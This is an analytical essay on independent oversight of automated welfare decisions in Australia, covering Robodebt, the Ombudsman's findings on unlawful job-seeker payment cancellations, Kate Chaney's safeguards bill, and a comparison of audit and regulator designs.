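In his submission as Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Use of automated decision-making by government*, Iain Anderson (2025) urged the government to settle the role of outside oversight as part of the framework instead of leaving it for later. He noted that the consultation paper did not explore the subject beyond requiring agencies to arrange regular external audits.

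Anderson wanted the law to bar agencies from automating decisions that require discretion. He considered an exception for agencies that could guarantee to follow administrative law, but doubted that any agency could make such a guarantee binding or promise to put everything right if the system failed. He also wanted safeguards to apply broadly. If they covered only actions with a direct effect on someone's rights, an agency could avoid them by interpreting "direct" narrowly.

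Anderson was especially worried that vendors' commercial interests would defeat transparency. In two Australian cases, one concerning rent subsidies, people tried to use state freedom of information laws to find out how outside software had affected decisions about them. Both failed because the vendor had the information and the agency did not legally "hold" it. He argued that if an agency does not publish its rules and algorithms, somebody independent must still be able to examine them. He compared this with the tribunal's power to review security assessments by ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, without making secret material public.

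Because software can make errors on a large scale, Anderson also wanted agencies to prepare remedies on the same scale, such as waiving debts or paying entitlements for everyone affected. He did not ask for a specific budget, staff numbers or a power to suspend systems. This leaves the case for his office as the auditor incomplete, since its recent extra money was for complaints.

#### A plan and a bill

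In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would develop the framework. iTnews reported it as one of five AI safety priorities, which is an odd category for it because the department says most federal automation consists of relatively simple rules. The announcement came three years after the royal commission's report and 18 months after the consultation closed.

Meanwhile the government was moving in the opposite direction on discretion. Its disability insurance bill, as iTnews described it that month, would allow computers to make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion and forming a judgement. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned that the bill would make an automated decision harder to review. Parliament passed the bill in August, amid denials about automation and a possible role for the software company Palantir, according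 to Weisenberger (2026), in *Robodebt encore?*

On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill. She told parliament that the government had accepted both recommendations and implemented neither, as The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports. The bill would not give agencies any new authority to automate. It would set conditions for automation that other laws already allow, according to the machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026):

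| Subject | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Scope | Cover significant automated action by federal government bodies |
| Prohibitions | Ban unlawful automation and, with exceptions, the automation of discretionary judgements |
| Risk assessment | Require one before an agency automates an action the bill covers |
| Notice | Require agencies to tell people about an automated decision and explain it meaningfully |
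| Override | Require that humans can override high-risk systems |
| Review | Preserve existing ways of challenging a decision |
| Register | Create a public register of systems |
| Ombudsman | Give the Ombudsman functions to review and audit |

The bill would have covered Robodebt, since it applies whether or not the software counts as AI. Although unlawful decisions are already prohibited, a specific ban on unlawful automation, with a risk assessment before launch, would oblige an agency to consider whether its system was legal before using it. An outsider could later check what the agency knew at that point.

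In *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, Chaney (2026) wants agencies to publish how each system works, including its weights and pre-launch test results, with few exceptions. She also wants rapid internal review of high-risk decisions, since a 90-day wait can be dangerous for someone who needs care. She says an outside reviewer should be able to make a new decision without going back to the formula, which Australia's disability scheme would not allow. She calls independent oversight one of the most important requirements and says the overseer, such as the Ombudsman, must have adequate money and powers.

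The paper draws on 761 responses to an MP's survey in her Perth electorate. Nearly 80 per cent supported independent oversight, and just under 65 per cent supported publishing details of how systems work. People who answer such a survey probably care more about automation than most, so the figures are better evidence of which safeguards respondents prefer than of how many Australians want reform.

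Neither Chaney's paper nor the summary of the bill mentions giving the Ombudsman the power to suspend a system. If the Ombudsman could only audit and recommend, Chaney's bill would implement recommendation 17.2 without making the oversight enforceable. A claimant could still go to court and argue that an agency had broken the new law, using an audit report as evidence.

The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is working on its own safeguards, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). A spokesperson for the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, said the department was still consulting to make sure the framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable". OPAX records no progress on the bill after the day Chaney introduced it.

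### How the designs compare

The entries below are rough judgements about a typical version of each design. The law that creates a body can change most of them.

| Design | Independence | Access | Technical skill | Speed | Power to suspend a system | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman with audit functions | High, but the government sets its budget | Strong legal powers over agencies; weaker over vendors | Good on fair procedure, limited on code | Months for an investigation; slow across many systems | Usually none | Low to start, higher with real audits |
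| National audit office | High | Wide access to public records | Good on sampling and controls | A few systems a year | None | Moderate |
| Data protection or AI authority | High | Files, premises and sometimes code | Good on data, limited on benefits law | Often starts with a complaint | Often, within its remit | Moderate |
| Dedicated regulator | High if the law protects it | As wide as its law allows | Can recruit specialists | Years to set up | If its law grants one | High |
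| Panel before use | Low if its members are officials | What the agency submits | High | Weeks or months, before any harm | Can block a launch only if its approval is binding | Low |
| Accredited private auditors | Low if the agency pays, higher if a public fund does | Depends on a legal right | High | Many audits at once | None | High for each audit |
| Public approval | Independent of the agency but not of politics | What the agency or an auditor publishes | Low | Slow | Can refuse a launch | Low, apart from delay |

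The bodies with the best access to government files usually cannot stop an automated system. An ombudsman and an audit office would therefore provide weak oversight on their own, since an agency could ignore both. A panel and a public vote have a different weakness, since both depend on the agency's account of its own software.

### Which designs cover each other's gaps

A check before launch works best alongside audits of the running system. The departments' lawyers had already given their advice on Robodebt by early 2015, so a panel with the right to see it could have stopped the scheme then. A check before launch would have missed Arkansas's diabetes error if the vendor had installed the faulty version after approval, but a later audit with live test cases could have found it.

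Complaints and random samples also find different faults. A random sample will often miss a rare fault. If such a fault affects 200 people and 5 per cent of them complain to the same office, that office receives ten similar complaints and has good reason to investigate. But the people most at risk may complain least. Raji and colleagues cite research in which residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report problems with their streets. A random sample includes claimants who would never write to an ombudsman.

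Private auditors can provide the staff for those samples, as long as a public body chooses and pays them. If 60 high-risk systems each needed an audit every three years, at $300,000 per audit, the 20 audits a year would cost $6 million. Robodebt's two settlements totaled about $660 million, enough to pay for 110 years of these audits. Agencies could finance the audits through a fixed levy, so that they couldn't reward a lenient auditor. The public body would still need enough expertise to recheck some of the auditors' work.

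Somebody must then be able to act on the findings. One possibility is to let the Ombudsman ask a tribunal or court to suspend a system when an agency rejects a serious finding. The agency would have a chance to defend itself, and the Ombudsman would not be both investigator and judge. A dedicated regulator could order the suspension itself, and faster, but agencies would need a separate way to appeal.

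A power to suspend needs limits in social security, because switching off the software that pays a pension would do more harm than most of its errors. A suspension order should usually stop only the decisions that take something away. In Robodebt's case, the agency could have stopped sending debt letters immediately without delaying anyone's payment. If a formula for setting care hours was faulty, the order could restore assessors' power to override the result and keep existing recipients on their old hours until the agency had corrected the fault. New applicants have no old hours to keep, so an official would have to decide their cases by hand.

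The law also has to say who leads. If an ombudsman, a privacy regulator and an audit office share responsibility, each may assume that another is examining a particular system. A shared register could show the date of each system's last audit and the agency's response to the findings, and name one body responsible for any system that nobody had examined.

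## Does independent oversight work, and what speaks against it?

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017 and the automated penalties for job seekers in 2025. The 2017 investigation helped the unlawful scheme continue. The 2025 investigation took six months to establish that two agencies had broken the law, and by then the agencies had stopped the unlawful cancellations.

### The investigation that Robodebt survived

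The Ombudsman opened the first investigation in early 2017, during a public outcry over Centrelink's debt letters, and reported that April. It criticised the letters and the online system and wanted the department to give people more help. It did not rule on whether the law allowed income averaging, and it was satisfied that the software calculated debts accurately from the information the department had. A false debt could meet that standard, because the department had only a yearly income total and the software averaged it correctly.

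Ministers and officials cited the report in defence of the scheme, which ran for another two and a half years. The royal commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman. It also counted the Ombudsman's office and the appeals tribunal among the checks that had failed to hinder the scheme.

The duty to assist the Ombudsman, which the government proposed after the royal commission, addresses the deception, but it does not help if an investigator leaves out the main question. Social security law was public, so a lawyer who compared it with a single averaged debt could have seen the problem whatever officials disclosed.

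### When "must" became "may"

The Targeted Compliance Framework is the penalty system for job seekers who miss appointments, apply for too few jobs or fail to meet other requirements of their benefit. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for it. Private companies, called providers, supervise most job seekers and record a demerit when someone fails to meet a requirement without a valid reason.

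After five demerits in six months, Services Australia interviews the person. If it finds them capable of meeting their duties, they enter the Penalty Zone. Their first failure there without a reasonable excuse costs them one week's payment, and the second costs two weeks'. A third cancels the payment, and they have to wait four weeks and apply again.

Until April 2022, the law required the government to cancel the payment at that third step. An amendment that took effect on 8 April replaced "must" with "may", so an official who found no reasonable excuse also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response. The government's explanation of the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

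Nobody changed the software, so it still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. The officials did not consider the new question either. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that these cancellations were unlawful.

The automated cancellations affected 964 people before the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) paused them on 4 July 2024. After that date, another 45 people lost payments to automated cancellations under a different provision. (Some copies of the report show 9,642 instead of 964 because the footnote mark "2" has run into the number.) Most of these people had little to fall back on. The benefit usually paid between $715 and $837 a fortnight, while researchers put the poverty line for a single adult at $978 (amounts in this section are in Australian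 dollars).

### Why the internal checks missed it

DEWR believed that the amendment only brought the law into line with existing practice. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automated process worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording would require.

Services Australia came close to catching the problem. In April 2021 it asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill was not meant to change any process, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. The bill went to Parliament a month later.

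DEWR tested each software release against its business rules, which still called for cancellation, so the software passed. Services Australia's quality checkers looked for decisions that the law did not support, but they assumed the automation was lawful. Both agencies compared the software with their own understanding of the law. A tester could have exposed the fault with a single test case by entering a person who had no excuse but deserved leniency, then looking for a way to record a decision not to cancel.

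The internal checks did find programming errors. Two errors had kept people in the Penalty Zone too long, affecting 1,165 job seekers. Fixing them caused a third, which imposed 99 wrong penalties on 73 people, and DEWR's routine checks found that one too. The checks detected software that didn't follow the rules, but missed where the rules themselves conflicted with the law.

### Ten months to stop

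In September 2023, 17 months after the law changed, outside lawyers noticed the problem while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice on it and received a draft in March 2024. The Secretary, the department's head, paused the cancellations that July.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought it unclear whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, but considered the draft advice reason enough to stop. The department appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers by continuing. The software made 985 cancellations over 27 months. If they were spread evenly, about 350 came after the lawyers' first warning and more than 100 after the draft advice.

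DEWR did not announce the pause. It told the Ombudsman on 27 November 2024, nearly five months later, and the Australian Council of Social Service raised its own concerns with the Ombudsman the following week. In February 2025, Services Australia was still warning people with two penalties that another failure could cancel their payment.

An outsider noticed the error first, but only by chance. The lawyers could advise the department but not stop it. The Ombudsman learned of the problem after the cancellations had ended.

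### Who got their money back

DEWR did not compensate everyone whose payment it had unlawfully cancelled. It reviewed each case and recommended compensation only where it judged that the person had lost out, because an official using the new discretion properly would not have cancelled. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), published that December, includes the results:

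| Stage of the review | People |
|---|---|
| Recommended from the department's own records | 603 |
| Asked to send more information | 361 |
| Sent it | 54 |
| Recommended after sending it | 37 |
| Recommended after a second look at the records | 11 |
| Recommended in total | 651 |

By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of $872,963.80, an average of about $1,445. That is roughly four weeks of the basic payment, and it included nothing for late fees or emergency loans. Nobody had made the separate claim required to get more.

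DEWR's approach has some logic, because lawful discretion could have led to the same cancellation in some cases. But nobody exercised that discretion at the time, and the department was now guessing the result from records not kept for that purpose. The Ombudsman said the approach was neither fair nor reasonable. DEWR expected people to find old information to correct the agencies' mistake, and the first letter did not tell them when the cancellation had happened.

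Only 15 per cent of the people DEWR asked for more information sent any, though it accepted more than two-thirds of those who did. Some of the others may have had no loss to report. But as with the second Robodebt settlement, a process that depends on people coming forward is likely to miss many who are owed money.

Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people made up 46 per cent of the people whose payments were unlawfully cancelled, but on average 16 per cent of those using the providers' service. The software cancelled every payment that reached the third step, so this difference probably arose earlier, when providers set people's duties and recorded demerits. An audit of the cancellation software alone could not have explained the difference.

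#### The wider group

The software also cancelled payments when job seekers failed to reconnect with their provider within four weeks of being told to, but it generally counted from the wrong date and acted about two days early. Economic Justice Australia, a network of legal centres, says its analysis found that roughly 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally, which would be more than 300 times the Ombudsman's figure. The number of people harmed is probably much smaller, since someone who stopped reporting because they had found a job would have lost nothing when the payment ended two days early.

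The government set aside money for further compensation in December 2025, according to DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The terms are in DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*. The compensation covers faulty four-week cancellations back to December 2020, and cancellations from April 2022 for refusing or losing work. In October 2026, the department began inviting claims from people it thinks are most likely to qualify.

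Claiming is easier than in the first round. A written statement is usually enough to claim the missing benefit, and other losses of up to $250 need little evidence. The Ombudsman had also asked DEWR to consider non-economic losses, including stress and trauma, but the scheme pays for stress only if it is connected with a physical or psychiatric injury.

### The safeguards Parliament ordered

The 2022 Act that introduced the word "may" also required DEWR's Secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, but set no deadline. The framework is a legal instrument that must cover natural justice, human rights, transparency and bias, privacy, and accessibility in digital employment services. The government at the time agreed to it in response to warnings from welfare groups about automation.

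DEWR drafted a framework and consulted on it in 2022 and 2023. After the Robodebt royal commission reported, the Secretary postponed it to match the government-wide rules on automated decisions that the Attorney-General's Department was developing. When the Ombudsman reported in August 2025, more than three years after the Act, there was still no framework. The Ombudsman thought DEWR could have made one and revised it later. The government-wide rules are still not finished, so waiting for them has left job seekers without either the framework or the rules.

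The draft required quality checks on the design of automated processes. The Ombudsman thought that better-developed checks could have reduced the risk of the cancellation error. That is plausible, but DEWR believed it already had such checks, and they would have missed the error unless somebody tested the software against the Act.

DEWR consulted on a new draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses in late October. The draft relies on general principles, according to the consultation page. An agency can more easily claim to follow a principle such as transparency than claim to have run a test that it did not run.

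### The penalties return

On 26 October 2026, DEWR resumed two parts of the system: cancelling payments after four weeks without reconnection, and suspending payments when someone refuses suitable work. It expects to restart the rest in early 2027, including the power it used unlawfully against the 964 people.

Simon Duggan, the department's Secretary, had promised in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that paused provisions would resume only once he was satisfied that they would operate lawfully. DEWR told Brookes that it was making the necessary changes to its software and improving guidance and training. The government has promised to involve human decision-makers in the penalties that are still paused.

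The promise may be sincere, but the department is judging whether its own repair has worked. The Ombudsman's first recommendation left that judgement to the Secretary. An enforceable system would have required an outside auditor to run test cases and confirm the result before DEWR restarted the cancellations.

In the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), five groups on DEWR's own advisory panel opposed the restart. They said the department had not answered their questions about lawfulness and that callers to its helpline routinely waited more than three hours. Long waits matter more when a payment ends after four weeks without contact. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that the Antipoverty Centre responded by publishing a guide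 to claimants' rights.

### What the outsiders changed

DEWR accepted all seven recommendations in the Ombudsman's first report, and Services Australia accepted the five that applied to it. The table shows where the recommendations stood in late 2026.

| Recommendation | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Do not resume the unlawful cancellations until the system follows the law | Still paused |
| Make the Digital Protections Framework | Draft only |
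| Settle who checks automated systems when a law changes | The two agencies have adopted a joint protocol |
| Train decision-makers every year | Compulsory for DEWR staff |
| Check continuously that the system follows the law | DEWR is testing and mapping its processes |
| Plan how to find errors and repair them on a large scale | DEWR is inviting more people to claim, but still decides case by case |
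| Correct errors quickly and tell the Ombudsman | No test until the next error |

The agencies completed the training and the protocol, which cost little and restrict nobody. Progress on the framework has been much slower, although it is the only item Parliament had already made compulsory. Services Australia rejected one recommendation in the second report, which was to review automatic suspensions in the Penalty Zone and ideally give people five days to respond first. It said this was a policy matter for DEWR.

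The Ombudsman's investigation, announced in February 2025, may also have prompted DEWR to pause two more kinds of penalty about a month later. DEWR already had legal and software reviews under way, so the investigation cannot fully explain the decision. The publicity may have mattered as much as the investigation itself, since DEWR had managed the first pause without telling the public.

#### Why organisations abandon algorithms

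In *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), Nari Johnson and colleagues studied 40 cases in which an organisation stopped designing, developing or using an algorithm because of its actual or potential harms. They found that campaigns to end an algorithm's use pass through six phases, which can repeat: discovery of the harm, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and the system's "death". Whether a campaign succeeds depends on the organisation and its social setting as well as on the technology.

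The Targeted Compliance Framework followed a different order. Lawyers hired by DEWR found the fault, and the department decided to pause before the wider public knew about it. Later publicity affected the compensation and the other penalties. DEWR has kept the system and is repairing it.

All 40 cases ended in abandonment, so they cannot show how often pressure fails. Some welfare systems have survived heavy criticism, including France's family benefits score and the DWP's model for advances. Where a welfare system was ended, someone usually had power over the agency: a court in the case of SyRI, a data protection authority in Sweden, and a city council in Amsterdam. These are only a few well-known cases, but they suggest that exposure works better when somebody has the power to act on it.

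### The objections

#### Oversight is slow and expensive

DEWR will have gone about two and a half years without using its power to cancel payments for repeated failures if it restarts cancellations in early 2027. Supporters of these penalties can fairly object that the department is not applying what Parliament enacted. Duggan told a Senate committee that the repairs needed substantial changes to software, procedures and staff training, according to Shepparton News.

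Most of that delay comes from repairing a system that nobody had checked against the new law. Checking it in April 2022 would have been far quicker. Job seekers keep their payments while the penalty is paused, so the delay costs them nothing.

It is less clear whether audits are worth the money. At the $300,000 per audit assumed earlier, a full audit would have cost about a third of the $936,000 in compensation recommended for the 964 people. That price is reasonable for this error alone, but not an obvious bargain. The audit would be better value if it also covered the four-week rule, under which the advocacy groups say the department cancelled more than 80,000 payments in a year. Rerunning a set of test cases whenever the law changes would cost less than a full audit.

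Delay is a more serious problem when a government launches a new payment, because claimants have to wait for the money. An overseer can let the payments begin and check a sample afterwards, requiring advance approval only for software that refuses claims or takes money away.

#### A weak audit protects a bad system

The 2017 Robodebt report is good evidence for this objection. Without the report, ministers would have had to defend the scheme on their own authority. When an independent body has examined a system, readers may reasonably assume that it checked whether the system was legal.

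The Ombudsman was more careful in 2025. DEWR sent the office drafts of its compensation plan and letters. The office commented but did not endorse them, because its investigation was still under way. It was therefore free to criticise the plan in December.

Private auditors can also reach unwelcome conclusions. Deloitte, which had approved Amsterdam's Smart Check, reviewed the Targeted Compliance Framework's software for DEWR and reported in June 2025 that it could give no assurance about the system's decisions. But Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found references in the report to nonexistent publications and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used generative AI and refunded part of its fee of about $440,000. DEWR maintained that the findings stood.

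Auditors should begin the report by stating which questions they did not examine, so that a minister cannot easily leave them out. They should also publish enough of their evidence for others to check. Rudge could find Deloitte's mistakes because DEWR had published the report.

#### Publishing the rules helps people cheat

Whether publishing a rule helps fraudsters depends on the kind of rule. Eligibility rules are already public in legislation, and people need them to claim correctly. Knowing that a benefit falls once earnings pass $150 a fortnight does not help anyone hide their earnings. Knowing the software's instruction to cancel a payment would not have helped a fraudster either, but a lawyer could have compared it with the Act.

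Fraud scores need more protection, because a fraudster who learns that applying from a particular type of account raises the score can use a different one. Secrecy has less value when a score uses facts that people cannot easily change, such as age, and these are often the facts that most need checking for discrimination. Agencies can show the full model to an auditor bound by confidentiality and publish the error rates and the results for each group. Random checks need no secrecy, since knowing that they exist does not help anyone avoid them.

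Care assessments are more vulnerable to exaggeration, because families may overstate their needs if they know how many points each answer earns. But knowing the points also lets an honest family notice when one misleading answer has reduced their hours of care. An assessor can check for exaggeration by visiting the home, whereas families cannot find a scoring error without knowing the points.

#### There are not enough auditors

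New Zealand's welfare ministry cited a shortage of skilled reviewers as one reason for rejecting external reviews. The Dutch audit court examines only three algorithms a year. The Ombudsman's investigation of a single penalty system took about ten months from its announcement to the publication of the second report.

The shortage is most severe for machine learning, but most benefits software does not use it. Lawyers found the cancellation error by reading the law, without needing to read any code. Tribunals, legal aid centres and benefits offices employ people who know how to check a decision against a statute, and an overseer could train some of them to run test cases. These staff are busy too, so the overseer would still have to start with systems that can stop a payment or raise a debt.

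#### Human officials make more mistakes

Checks by Services Australia may well have prevented wrongful penalties in this system. Between April 2022 and July 2024, the agency investigated 18,170 reports from providers that someone in the Penalty Zone had failed to comply. It rejected 27 per cent of them, or about 4,900, five times the number of unlawful cancellations. In 21 per cent of the rejected reports, a medical condition had prevented the person from complying, and in another 21 per cent the person had been confused about what they had to do.

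These figures do not show that software would have done better. Many providers lacked information that job seekers had given only to Services Australia, and software would have lacked it too. Officials rejected the providers' reports before the final penalty, whereas no one corrected the unlawful cancellations for years.

The objection is still a good reason to measure human decisions the same way as automated ones. Amsterdam did this and found its caseworkers were biased as well. A law that covered only software would miss the providers, who suspended payments 1.37 million times in 2023-24, affecting about 734,000 people. The Ombudsman could investigate them because its remit covers all administration, which is an argument for giving it the audit work.

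#### The policy does the harm, not the software

The five groups that opposed the October restart want the government to abolish the whole framework, including its suspensions and compulsory activities. On this view, an audit might only make a cruel system more accurate and easier to defend. According to Shepparton News, a parliamentary inquiry found in 2023 that the system had become focused on "kicking people off welfare". The employment minister, Amanda Rishworth, announced changes to it in May 2026.

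The critics are right that lawful penalties can leave people without food or rent, and that most people who temporarily lose money under this system lose it through suspensions rather than the cancellations the Ombudsman found unlawful. Auditors have no authority to decide whether job seekers should face penalties. They can publish data on who is penalised, such as the 46 per cent figure, but voters and politicians may know this and keep the policy anyway.

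In this case, however, the software was harsher than the policy. Parliament decided in 2022 to let officials show leniency, but for 27 months no job seeker at the third step received it. An audit could have shown Parliament that its amendment was having no effect.
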